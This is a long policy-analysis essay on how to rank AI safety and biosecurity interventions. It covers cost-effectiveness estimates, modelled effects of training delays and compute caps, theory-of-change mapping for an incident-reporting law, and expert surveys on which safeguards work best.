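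The full model produces larger sums. The main case assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, that money can eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, and it was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

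Optimal spending is zero when the risk is tiny or when spending does little to reduce it. If safety spending were a fifth as effective as in the main case, the optimum would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Jones had no data on how effective it is, so the simulations vary the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%. The case for a large budget therefore depends on finding interventions that work, which is the purpose of ranking them.

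Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also justify a very large budget. They find that a planner concerned for everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even if its probability is only about 1%, the bottom of the expert range. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome, and no available intervention offers that guarantee.

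Errors in the estimates can change how interventions rank without changing whether each one is worth funding. If a life is valued at $11.8 million, the Department of Transportation's figure, the invented campaign for the AI law is worth funding in eight of the nine cases in the earlier table. A government with unlimited money could approve the campaign without settling the disputed figures, but one that had to choose between the campaign and the masks would need to settle them first.

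### Ranking measures at Australia's border

Australian biosecurity officials routinely compare individual measures. *Decision-making*, from the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA) at the University of Melbourne, describes their Risk Return Resource Allocation model, which estimates the risk and cost that would follow from a given pattern of spending. Officials consider how often a pest or disease arrives and how likely it is to establish itself, spread and do damage. They can then ask what another inspection team or a different cargo treatment would save.

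This is close to the formula for catastrophes, but with much better data. Ships and parcels arrive every day, inspectors find pests in some of them, and officials can check how many the inspectors miss. CEBRA (2024) includes a tool for comparing border control scenarios and examines what happens when inspection or treatment becomes more or less effective. Border officials can partly measure the share of risk removed, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to assume.

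A simple ranking can mislead even when the data are good. In *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures*, Kompas, Chu and colleagues criticise the usual practice of choosing the project with the highest average ratio of benefits to costs, and propose dividing the budget among threats and measures instead. Suppose the first $10 million spent on quarantine prevents $100 million of damage and the second prevents only $20 million, while the first $10 million spent on surveillance prevents $50 million and the second $20 million. An official with $20 million would prevent $120 million of damage by spending it all on quarantine, which has the better average ratio, but $150 million by splitting it equally between the two.

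CEBRA has also modelled the value of Australia's biosecurity system as a whole. Vinehealth's *biosecurity worth 314 billion* (2021) reports that CEBRA found the system would prevent 314 billion Australian dollars of damage over 50 years, about $30 for every dollar the government invests. This average supports having the system, but it doesn't show whether the next dollar should go to inspectors or to surveillance, and that dollar might return much less than $30.

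The ranking also needs constant updating. CEBRA says on a project page that the department needs an improved version of the existing prioritisation model because current arrangements are "unsustainable and not sufficiently responsive" as risks change. A ranking of AI safeguards would presumably need revising more often, with far fewer observations to go on.

### The dispute over the PASTEUR Act

The amount a campaign adds to a policy's chance of adoption is at least as hard to estimate as the share of risk the policy would remove. The PASTEUR Act, a proposed American law, is an example. Under it, the government would pay drug companies a subscription for new antibiotics, so that they could earn a return without selling large quantities. Charity Entrepreneurship (now Ambitious Impact), which researches ideas for new charities, recommended a charity to campaign for such payments after narrowing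 down about 200 ideas.

In one of its models, advocacy raised the act's chance of passing from 7.5% to 20%, and in an alternative estimate, from 10% to 17.5%. In the comments on *CE: Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (Ambitious Impact and weeatquince, 2023), Ben Stewart objected that both gains looked high. He cited a review of lobbying research with a central estimate of 2.5 percentage points, and a London School of Economics study that found an average effect of 0.05 points, 250 times smaller than the first model's gain of 12.5 points.

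Weeatquince, the pseudonymous staff member responsible for the alternative estimate, replied with evidence from other fields. The team had found success rates of 48% in 84 case studies of road safety policy and 47% in 62 case studies of food fortification, and scaled these down. But the model's input should have been the difference that advocacy made, not the overall success rate. Some of the policies would have passed anyway, and people are more likely to write up a campaign that won. Weeatquince conceded that the gain of 7.5 points was "guesswork", based on intuitions from cases mostly outside the United States.

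The lower figures were also uncertain. Matt Lerner, who wrote the lobbying review, said its 2.5-point figure was illustrative and came from a rough sense of the studies. The London average covers many kinds of lobbying, including efforts that had no chance of success. Weeatquince argued that advocates achieve most when a proposal might pass anyway, and that raising a bill's chance of passing from 15% to 40% is about as easy as raising it from 1% to 5%. If that is right, the amount advocacy adds to a proposal's chance of adoption depends on political conditions and can change within months, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest.

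Stewart also pointed out that the dispute did not change the decision, because even if advocacy added only 0.03 points, the campaign would gain a year of healthy life for about $35, which is very cheap. But a campaign whose effect is uncertain by a factor of 250 could rank almost anywhere on a list of interventions. Nobody in the discussion had structured forecasts of a bill's chances with and without a campaign, which might narrow the range.

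### What a six-week training delay achieves

AI policy now has some estimates of this kind. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic is putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for at least six weeks to allow more work on security and alignment.

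The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the measure through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so most of the progress happens on schedule. Crediting the measure with the full six weeks would overstate its modelled effect on timing by a factor of 14 to 21.

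The group has also used its modelling to estimate the effects of other ways to slow development. Two of them impose a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. The fourth measure below, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), limits the share of computing power that companies may use to make models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
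| One pretraining run put off for 6 weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development |

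The milestones differ and the uncertainty is wide, but the gaps between most of these measures are large enough to be informative. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) obtained similar figures for delays to superintelligence: 126 days from a 60-day waiting period and 37 days from a 14-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement shows that the calculation is repeatable but is not independent evidence that the model is right.

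Ordering interventions by days of delay does not rank them by cost-effectiveness, because some are harder to bring about than others. Anthropic has already adopted its own delay, whereas a cap would need legislation or an agreement between companies. Suppose a campaign raised the chance of a cap by one percentage point. It would add 3.65 days of expected delay, slightly more than Anthropic's delay, but 99 times out of 100 it would make no difference. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post from the same forecasting group, concludes that caps are about as good as restrictions on using new models for research, or slightly better. It recommends pushing for whichever turns out to be much more feasible.

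The estimate also omits the value of each day of delay, which depends on how people use the time. Two days of intensive security work could be worth more than two months in which nothing changes. The delay's influence on other companies is missing too. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices at one company put pressure on the others to match them. If Anthropic's delay led a competitor to adopt even a short waiting period, this indirect effect could easily exceed the direct one, but nobody has quantified it.

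### Invented precision

A figure like "$400,000 per life" looks like a measurement but is a product of guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept this about their own figures, and say that the models are useful for comparing orders of magnitude, not as precise measures of risk. Analysts can therefore use such figures to rank interventions when the gaps are very large, but should treat two interventions at $400,000 and $600,000 per life as tied.

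An official who picks the campaign over the masks without calculating is still assuming that the campaign does more good for the money. Writing the figures down at least lets other people challenge them. Stewart could dispute the 12.5 points because Charity Entrepreneurship had published its spreadsheet, and within days the disagreement had narrowed to one number that both sides agreed was weak.

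### Tiny probabilities and discounting

If the harm is large enough, it can outweigh every other term in the formula. With 10 million billion years of life at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 years of life, as much as saving 200 people who each have 50 years left. Nobody can distinguish an effect that small from zero, or from a slight increase in the risk. Yet a funder who ranked strictly by expected value would put almost any proposal said to reduce the risk of extinction above measures that demonstrably save lives.

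Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning "overshoots". It would commit governments to paying researchers to abandon even slightly risky technologies, or to building sealed colonies that could restart civilisation, while cutting pensions and medical care to fund this, which voters would not accept. They propose counting the interests of people alive today, plus whatever those people are willing to pay for the sake of the future. On that basis a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk saves less than a hundredth of a life, which largely removes the problem. Anyone who believes that future people matter equally will feel that this approach leaves out most of what is at stake. Shulman and Thornley reply that their policy would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on concern for the far future, because governments currently do so little that even the interests of people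 alive today justify doing much more.

Counting future generations changes how extinction compares with lesser harms, but it does not change the ranking of two safeguards that both work only by preventing extinction, because it multiplies both scores by the same amount.

Discounting, which gives future benefits less weight the later they arrive, is a gentler way to limit the influence of the far future. Government economists justify it because money could earn a return elsewhere and people prefer benefits sooner. Applied to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, it reduces the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Prevention then still costs less than the $100,000 that rich countries typically accept for a year of healthy life if we use the risk estimate from an informal survey of conference participants, but not if we use either of the other two estimates. The case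 for funding prevention over ordinary health care therefore depends on that survey.

The choice of discount rate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one intervention would prevent 100 deaths five years from now and another, at the same cost, would prevent 200 deaths 30 years from now. American agencies use rates from 2% to 7% a year. At 2%, the first intervention is equivalent to preventing 91 deaths today and the second to preventing 110, so the second ranks higher. At 7%, the figures are 71 and 26, so the first ranks higher. The rate matters less for dangers expected within a decade, which is when many AI researchers now expect those from AI, because even at 7% a benefit ten years away keeps about half its value.

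### Forgone benefits

Funders' calculations often leave out costs to everyone else. If the hypothetical law on AI models cost companies and researchers $100 million a year for ten years, a campaign that made it 5 percentage points more likely to pass would have an expected cost to them of $50 million. Adding that to the $10 million spent on the campaign raises the cost per life saved from $400,000 to $2.4 million. A voluntary standard that had ranked below the campaign might now rank above it.

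The largest downside of measures that slow AI down could be the benefits forgone. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty. The same arithmetic can include such losses. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A year's delay would then lead to a million deaths. It would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people by more than 0.02 percentage points.

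Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways an AI company could get more computing power for safety research, ranking them by the benefits customers would forgo. If the company takes the power from its customers, they get less service now. If it takes the power from its research on more capable models, customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research would eventually release. In Gan's main scenario, customers lose less from cutting capabilities research if they would end up with less than 63.5% of the company's computing power once development was complete. Above that level, they lose less if the company takes the power from them straight away.

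Taking it from customers, who would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the risk falls to 14%, but the 63.5% threshold stays the same. People who disagree sharply about the danger could therefore agree on which option sacrifices less. All these numbers come from a scenario built on judgements about risk, and Gan shows that the threshold changes with other assumptions, such as how much delay a cut in research causes.

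Estimates of the strategic harm from slowing down also differ. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a slowdown might reduce the United States' overall speed little or not at all, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. A short delay may do little strategic harm on both views, while the harm from a long one depends on whether China also slows down.

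### What is easy to measure

Analysts can score a safeguard more confidently when its effects show up in data, so rankings tend to favour measures with countable results. Charity Entrepreneurship's staff, for example, said they were sceptical of any organisation without a clear way to measure its impact, and they counted lives saved over the next 50 years. They wanted ideas that would both improve health soon and reduce the risk of global catastrophe, but they acknowledged that in practice they probably leaned towards the near term.

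The preference for measurable results is reasonable, because a charity that can see whether it is succeeding can correct its mistakes, while one that works against an unprecedented disaster may continue for decades without learning that its approach is useless. But analysts who leave out an effect because they cannot measure it are in practice valuing it at zero, which is often a worse guess than a wide range. The estimate of two to three days for Anthropic's delay has this weakness. A forecaster can model a postponed training run, but has no obvious way to model what the company's security staff will find in the extra six weeks.

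## What does mapping a theory of change show about an intervention?

A theory of change lists the steps that must happen for an intervention to work. For six extra weeks to matter, for example, Anthropic's security staff must find a weakness, managers must let them fix it before training begins, and the fix must hold against a real attack. A forecaster can list these steps even without being able to predict what the staff will find. The list replaces one large guess, such as the share of risk removed, with several smaller ones about what particular people will do.

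### Working backwards from the outcome

Analysts usually build the list backwards from the goal, a procedure called backward mapping. Someone who reasons forwards from a favourite measure can nearly always imagine a good result.

1. State the outcome precisely enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened. "Safer AI" is too vague.
2. Ask what must be true just before that outcome, then what must be true before that, until you reach something a funder or official can do now.
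3. Name the person or organisation responsible for each step, and their reason for taking it.
4. Write down the assumption behind each link.
5. Attach an observable sign of success to each link, so that a failure is visible before the whole plan has failed.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators do a similar exercise, starting with the harm. If the harm is discrimination, for example, they would ask whether it comes from biased training data, the way an institution uses the system, or wider inequality. They would then work out where they could intervene, where intervening would have the most effect, and what evidence would distinguish between the possible causes. If a hiring system discriminates mainly because of how employers use its scores, even a popular rule about training data will do little to reduce the discrimination.

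### A law on incident reporting

Mandatory incident reporting makes a good example because its benefit is so indirect. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses that could have done. Suppose that a fault in one company's AI agent nearly shuts down a hospital's records. The outcome to aim for is that the same fault does not shut down another hospital a year later. Someone judging each link separately might give these invented probabilities:

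| Link | Who must act | Assumption | Sign of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | Legislators | Industry does not block it | The bill leaves committee | 0.4 |
| Companies comply | AI companies | They notice incidents and fear penalties for silence | Reports arrive about events the press had missed | 0.7 |
| Reports are informative | Company engineers | Everyone shares a definition of "incident" | Officials can identify the cause from the report | 0.5 |
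| The regulator acts | Regulator | It has technical staff and legal powers | Warnings go out within weeks | 0.4 |
| The action prevents the harm | Other AI companies | A fix exists and they install it in time | The fault stops recurring | 0.3 |

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0168, or about 1.7%

The law could still be worth passing with a 1.7% chance of preventing the second shutdown. If that shutdown would cost £1 billion, a 1.7% chance of preventing it is worth about £17 million on average, and the law might prevent other harms too. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows where extra effort would help. An increase of a given size raises the total most when it is made to the least likely link. Adding ten percentage points to the last link, which is the least likely, raises the total to 2.2%, while adding ten points to compliance raises it only to 1.9%.

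The best link to strengthen also depends on cost. If £1 million spent on a campaign would raise the law's chance of passing from 40% to 45%, the total would rise to 1.9%. If the same money spent on analysts would raise the regulator's chance of acting from 40% to 60%, the total would rise to 2.5%. A funder could also wait to see whether the law passed before paying for the analysts, and save the money if it failed. In California, SB 53 already requires incident reports, so the first link is complete and the total on these figures is 4.2%. A funder there should look at the later links.

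Strengthening one link can weaken another. In 2023 Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected proposals for AI incident reporting, several of which addressed companies' reluctance to report. A company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment, while others get most of the benefits. The suggested remedies include confidentiality, a neutral body to anonymise reports, and limited immunity from fines for near misses. If a legislator instead made it easier to punish companies, the regulator's chance of acting might rise from 0.4 to 0.6, but frightened companies would write vaguer reports. If that cut the third link from 0.5 to 0.3, the total would fall to 1.5%.

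Reports can be vague even when companies don't fear punishment. Wei and Heim found no consensus on what counted as an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Without a shared definition, the regulator may receive thousands of reports that it cannot compare. Agreeing on a definition takes little effort compared with passing a law.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Dividing a plan into enough steps can make it look hopeless. Ten steps estimated at 80% each give the plan an 11% chance of success, but if the true chance of each step is 95%, the plan's chance is 60%. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six hurdles with even odds at each. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence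 are especially prone to this mistake, because they hesitate to write 95% even where it is right.

The blogger jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the fault that Yudkowsky put first. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and people rarely revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine this. The reporting law illustrates the correction. Suppose that the political climate is equally likely to be favourable or hostile to regulation:

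| Climate | Law passes | Regulator acts on a good report |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 70% | 60% |
| Hostile | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

The averages match the figures used above. But when the law passes, the climate is favourable seven times out of eight. The regulator's chance of acting once the law has passed is therefore 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%, and the total rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

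The correction can also lower the estimate. Legislators often get a bill through by weakening it, as California's did when they removed compulsory audits from SB 53. If a reporting law could pass only with a smaller enforcement budget, the chance of the regulator acting once the law was in force might fall to 30%, and the total to 1.3%.

The estimate also needs a separate correction for alternative routes. Other companies might read a published report and fix the fault themselves, without waiting for the regulator. If each informative report had a 20% chance of preventing the harm this way, this second route would succeed 2.8% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2). Adding that to 2.3% gives 5.1%, but this double-counts the cases in which both routes would have worked. If the two routes are independent once a good report exists, the total is 4.6%, nearly three times the original estimate.

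A hopeful analyst can abuse this step, as a sceptical one can abuse the multiplication. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates of the chances of many alternative routes add up to a very large one. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, but if the true figure for each is 5%, that chance is only 40%.

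People who don't multiply the probabilities of each step tend to be too optimistic about plans with many steps. Farnam Street's article on this bias, *Mental Model*, quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 observation that a complex system can easily fail even when each component is reliable. Campaigners for a law have usually spent years thinking about how to pass it and much less time on who will read the reports. For them, a low product is probably a useful correction, provided that they then check whether the steps are correlated and look for other routes.

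### The plans behind the goals

The outcome considered so far has been a single prevented accident, but analysts disagree about what success would look like for AI risk as a whole. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about long-term AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage very powerful AI with lasting good results. It also asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce accident risk" but broader than a single intervention. An equivalent in global health would be "develop better malaria vaccines".

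Michael Aird, who helped to run the survey, described the leading plans in a 2023 podcast, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He drew mostly on the responses:

- An international regime monitors AI development and enforces limits, somewhat as treaties and inspectors do for nuclear weapons.
- The United States and its allies use their influence, including export controls on chips, to prevent unsafe development.
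- The leading companies put safety first and coordinate, and governments later turn their best practices into regulation.
- One company builds an AI system that is just capable enough to help end the period of greatest danger, and that reliably does what its operators intend.
- Humanity muddles through with many partial safeguards and more competent institutions.

The public announcement does not list which of the 53 goals had the most support or caused the most disagreement. Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder with a policy on sharing them further. Readers had to ask for access at first, but Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link. Two training programmes put the report on their reading lists, so it reached people entering the field more readily than it reached legislators.

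The ratings would also be a poor guide to current priorities because the survey closed just before or around the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In a later comment to readers, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that ChatGPT and other events had opened new policy windows and that the report might now seem to have odd omissions. The think tank later commissioned Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, which reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations to find where more money or staff would reduce risk most. Unlike a survey of opinions about goals, this approach measures how crowded each area is.

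Aird's way of connecting plans to goals is still useful. He would weight each plan by how much attention it deserves, which may differ from its chance of success because a plan that is likely to succeed may need no help. He would then ask how much each goal, and each concrete action beneath it, helps or harms each plan. For example, ways of tracking AI chips would help both an American-led regime and an international one. American export controls on chips to China probably help the American-led regime but may harm the international one by raising tension.

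An example with invented scores shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose chip tracking scores +4 under both plans, while export controls score +8 under the American plan and −6 under the international one. With the plans weighted equally, tracking would average 4 and export controls 1. Export controls would come first only if the American plan got more than about 71% of the weight. But Aird also acknowledged that the controls might give the United States leverage to bring China into an agreement. If that changed the −6 to +2, export controls would average 5 and come first even with equal weights.

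Funders often face this uncertainty about direction. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the survey, had written in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was often unsure whether achieving a goal would be good or bad for society. Such doubt can sharply reduce a goal's expected value. A goal with a 60% chance of doing £100 million of good and a 40% chance of doing £100 million of harm is worth £20 million on average, a fifth of what its supporters might expect. The foundation therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, as well as support for goals it had come to think were beneficial.

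### Rankings under different views of AI

The speed of AI progress matters as much as the choice of plan. If AI takes years to spread through hospitals, a regulator has time to act on early reports, and the last link in the reporting example might rise from 0.3 to 0.6, which would bring the total to 3.4%. If AI systems were improving themselves so fast that each model was obsolete within weeks, that link might fall to 0.05 and the total to 0.3%. Another measure with a 1% chance of preventing the harm in both cases would rank below incident reporting in the slow case and above it in the fast one.

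Benjamin Todd's answer is to choose measures that survive such disagreements. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), looks for interventions that are helpful, or at least roughly neutral, from many perspectives, and then for those most neglected relative to their potential. His 11 priorities are:

1. Speed up research on aligning and controlling AI.
2. Reveal what AI can do, through outside testing and tracking of computing power.
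3. Agree on red lines and emergency responses, including an off-switch.
4. Prepare for an international slowdown.
5. Maintain a balance of power between companies and countries.
6. Protect the most capable models from theft.
7. Reduce the worst pandemic risks.
8. Prepare for later problems, such as how to treat digital minds.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of this work.
10. Inform the public and train more people.
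11. Improve the list.

This rule leads Todd to favour preparing for a slowdown over demanding an immediate, indefinite pause. Preparing means working out how countries would verify a slowdown and talking to Chinese researchers, which would be useful to people who disagree about when to slow down. But the rule depends on whose perspectives count. Todd looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, and several items address an "intelligence explosion" that he says might take 3 to 12 months by default.

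By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay from the same school of thought, describes a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad set of defences that still work when a dangerous model is in circulation. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences and argue that it must become central.

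An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on the models and who may use them. It urged governments and industry to help society adapt as well.

The two positions overlap more than their starting points suggest. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, which fits Todd's second priority. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Todd's pandemic measures are a form of resilience, since a respirator works equally well whether or not AI helped to design the virus.

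Todd and Kapoor and colleagues differ most in what they would add or move down. If capable models will be widely available anyway, protecting the leading companies' models from theft gains less time than Todd hopes. Todd's list has no item on reforming institutions such as the clinical trials system, an example Kapoor and colleagues use. A funder unsure which view is right could reasonably begin with pandemic defence and independent measurement of AI's abilities, and leave the disputed items until the evidence on the pace of change improves. The funder would still need to map each "resilience" measure separately, because resilience is only a category.

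### Delay, detect, defend

Biosecurity has a simple theory of change, which makes gaps easy to see. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could assemble a virus from its published genetic sequence. Nobody yet knew of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, but some research projects aimed to identify such viruses and publish the results. Because such a virus could spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines, Esvelt proposed delaying access to it while building systems to detect outbreaks and protect people. The table compares his measures with those in Todd's seventh priority.

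| Stage | Esvelt's measures | Todd's pandemic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses; liability and insurance; screening of DNA orders | None |
| Detect | Sequencing all genetic material in samples, without looking for a particular pathogen | Sequencing wastewater |
| Defend | Respirators for essential workers; resilient supplies and early warnings to individuals; germ-killing lights | Better protective equipment; germ-killing lights and air filters; fast vaccines |

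The gap shown by the empty cell is hard to notice in a list. Todd's sixth priority, preventing the theft of AI models, might delay some attackers, but nothing in his list would stop someone who already had a sequence from ordering the DNA. Esvelt thinks that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He co-founded a foundation that develops such screening, so he has a reason to be optimistic. His figure also depends on every supplier screening orders, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. In 2022 it was easy to find suppliers outside the industry group whose members screen orders.

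Arranging measures by stage also shows which ones depend on each other. An alarm from wastewater sequencing saves few lives if essential workers have no respirators and stay at home, leaving cities without food, water or power. Incident reporting has the same weakness, because it detects problems but relies on somebody else to deal with them. In the first version of the worked example, an informative report had only a 12% chance of preventing the harm, because the regulator had a 40% chance of acting on it and the action had a 30% chance of working.

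Measures in the same row may be duplicates or backups. Two checks on DNA orders are duplicates if they rely on the same customer records. Respirators and germ-killing lights both block infection, but they are backups because they fail for different reasons. Respirators only work if people know about an outbreak and put them on, while the lights can run all the time. SecureBio, an organisation that Esvelt co-founded, still describes its work in terms of the three stages.

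### Sound proposals in no particular order

Mapping a theory of change is a good way to reject proposals because it exposes missing steps. A company's red lines achieve nothing if nobody tests whether a model has crossed them, and a reporting law fails if no official has the power to act on a report. An analyst can find such faults in an afternoon without estimating any probabilities. The fix is often obvious too, such as adding outside testing to the red lines.

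A complete map can still be wrong. The people who draw it often want funding for the intervention, and they can write a plausible assumption for every link. Red teams can test those assumptions, but only after someone has written them down.

Mapping can rule out some proposals, but it does not supply the numbers needed to rank the rest. An official with 40 proposals might use maps to discard the 15 that nobody has the means to carry out, and would then have to rank the other 25. If every probability in the reporting example were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 0.4%, and if every one were ten points higher, it would be 4.8%. Few experts could defend their estimates to within ten points, so a rival measure with a 2% chance of success could belong above or below the one in the example.

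## What do expert surveys say about which AI safeguards work best?

If few experts can defend such estimates alone, researchers can ask many of them and combine the answers, as several teams have done since 2023. In the survey that asked most directly what would work, incident reporting, external audits and risk assessments before release did best. But experts mostly rated how much they agreed with each safeguard, and they agreed with almost all of them, so the results are a better guide to which safeguards are popular than to how they rank.

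### Approval for nearly everything

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked specialists what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded in April and May 2023. Each rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs should" do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2).

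The average rating was 1.39, and experts disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. Seven practices, including outside audits, risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities, tied for the highest agreement at 98%. A majority agreed with every practice except notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model. About 42% agreed with that one, 13% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

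The survey's wording made disagreement difficult. Nobody disagreed that "AGI labs should establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment", which people who want light restrictions and people who want severe ones can both accept. Another statement was that labs should take "adequate" measures against espionage. The most disagreement, 16%, was with the statement that labs should not release models much more capable than any existing ones, which would clearly require a sacrifice from companies. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement. They also suggested 50 more practices, which brought the list from 50 to about 100.

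Schuett and colleagues wanted to find practices with enough support to become industry standards. Broad approval is useful for that purpose, but it does not help a regulator who can enforce only three of the 50 practices.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether 27 measures would work against four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each measure and each risk, respondents marked how far they agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" the risk.

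Incident reporting did best, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. At least 91% of respondents judged each measure technically feasible, meaning they did not tick a box marked "not feasible". That box was only for measures that science or engineering could not yet support, so a measure judged feasible could still be unaffordable or politically hopeless.

Even a survey question about effectiveness can mislead if it measures agreement, because the level of agreement shows how many experts expect an effect but not how large an effect they expect. Suppose ten experts consider staff training and a licensing regime. All ten think training would cut a risk by 1%. Six think licensing would cut it by 10%, and four think it would do nothing. If the experts count a 1% cut as effective, training gets 100% agreement and licensing gets 60%, even though their average estimate for licensing is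 a 6% cut, six times their estimate for training.

Parts of both surveys are also out of date. Uuk and colleagues' respondents were thinking of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. One of the 27 measures was to restrict "risky" abilities such as web browsing and carrying out long tasks, which have since become ordinary features of AI products.

### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the combination of ten measures that would reduce the risks most, so they had to choose 17 to leave out. The table compares the results of the two questions.

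| Measure | Agreement that it works, across the four risks | When experts could pick only ten |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Near the top |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Near the top |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | First, picked by almost two-thirds |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | Near the top |
| Outside review of a company's own testing | 63–83% | Picked by more than 40% |
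| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | Picked by more than 40% |
| Red lines that halt development or release | 51–78% | Picked by more than 40% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Picked by more than 40% |
| Ban on high-stakes uses | Mixed | Higher than on agreement |
| Access to models for outside researchers | | Lower than on agreement |

Incident reporting had the most agreement among the 76 experts, but audits came first when the same experts had to choose. The advice for a regulator who could afford only one of them therefore depends on which result the regulator uses.

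The order may have changed because some measures overlap. An expert who has already picked outside audits may think that access for outside researchers would add little, since both let outsiders examine the model. If so, the combinations are the better guide, because governments also adopt measures in combination. However, Uuk and colleagues warn that the survey was complicated and that inconsistent answers may explain some of the differences.

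The experts each picked ten of the 27 measures. If they had picked at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of their lists, so a measure picked by just over 40% did little better than chance. The result for audits is much stronger than the results for measures in the middle of the table. The experts also did not rank their ten choices.

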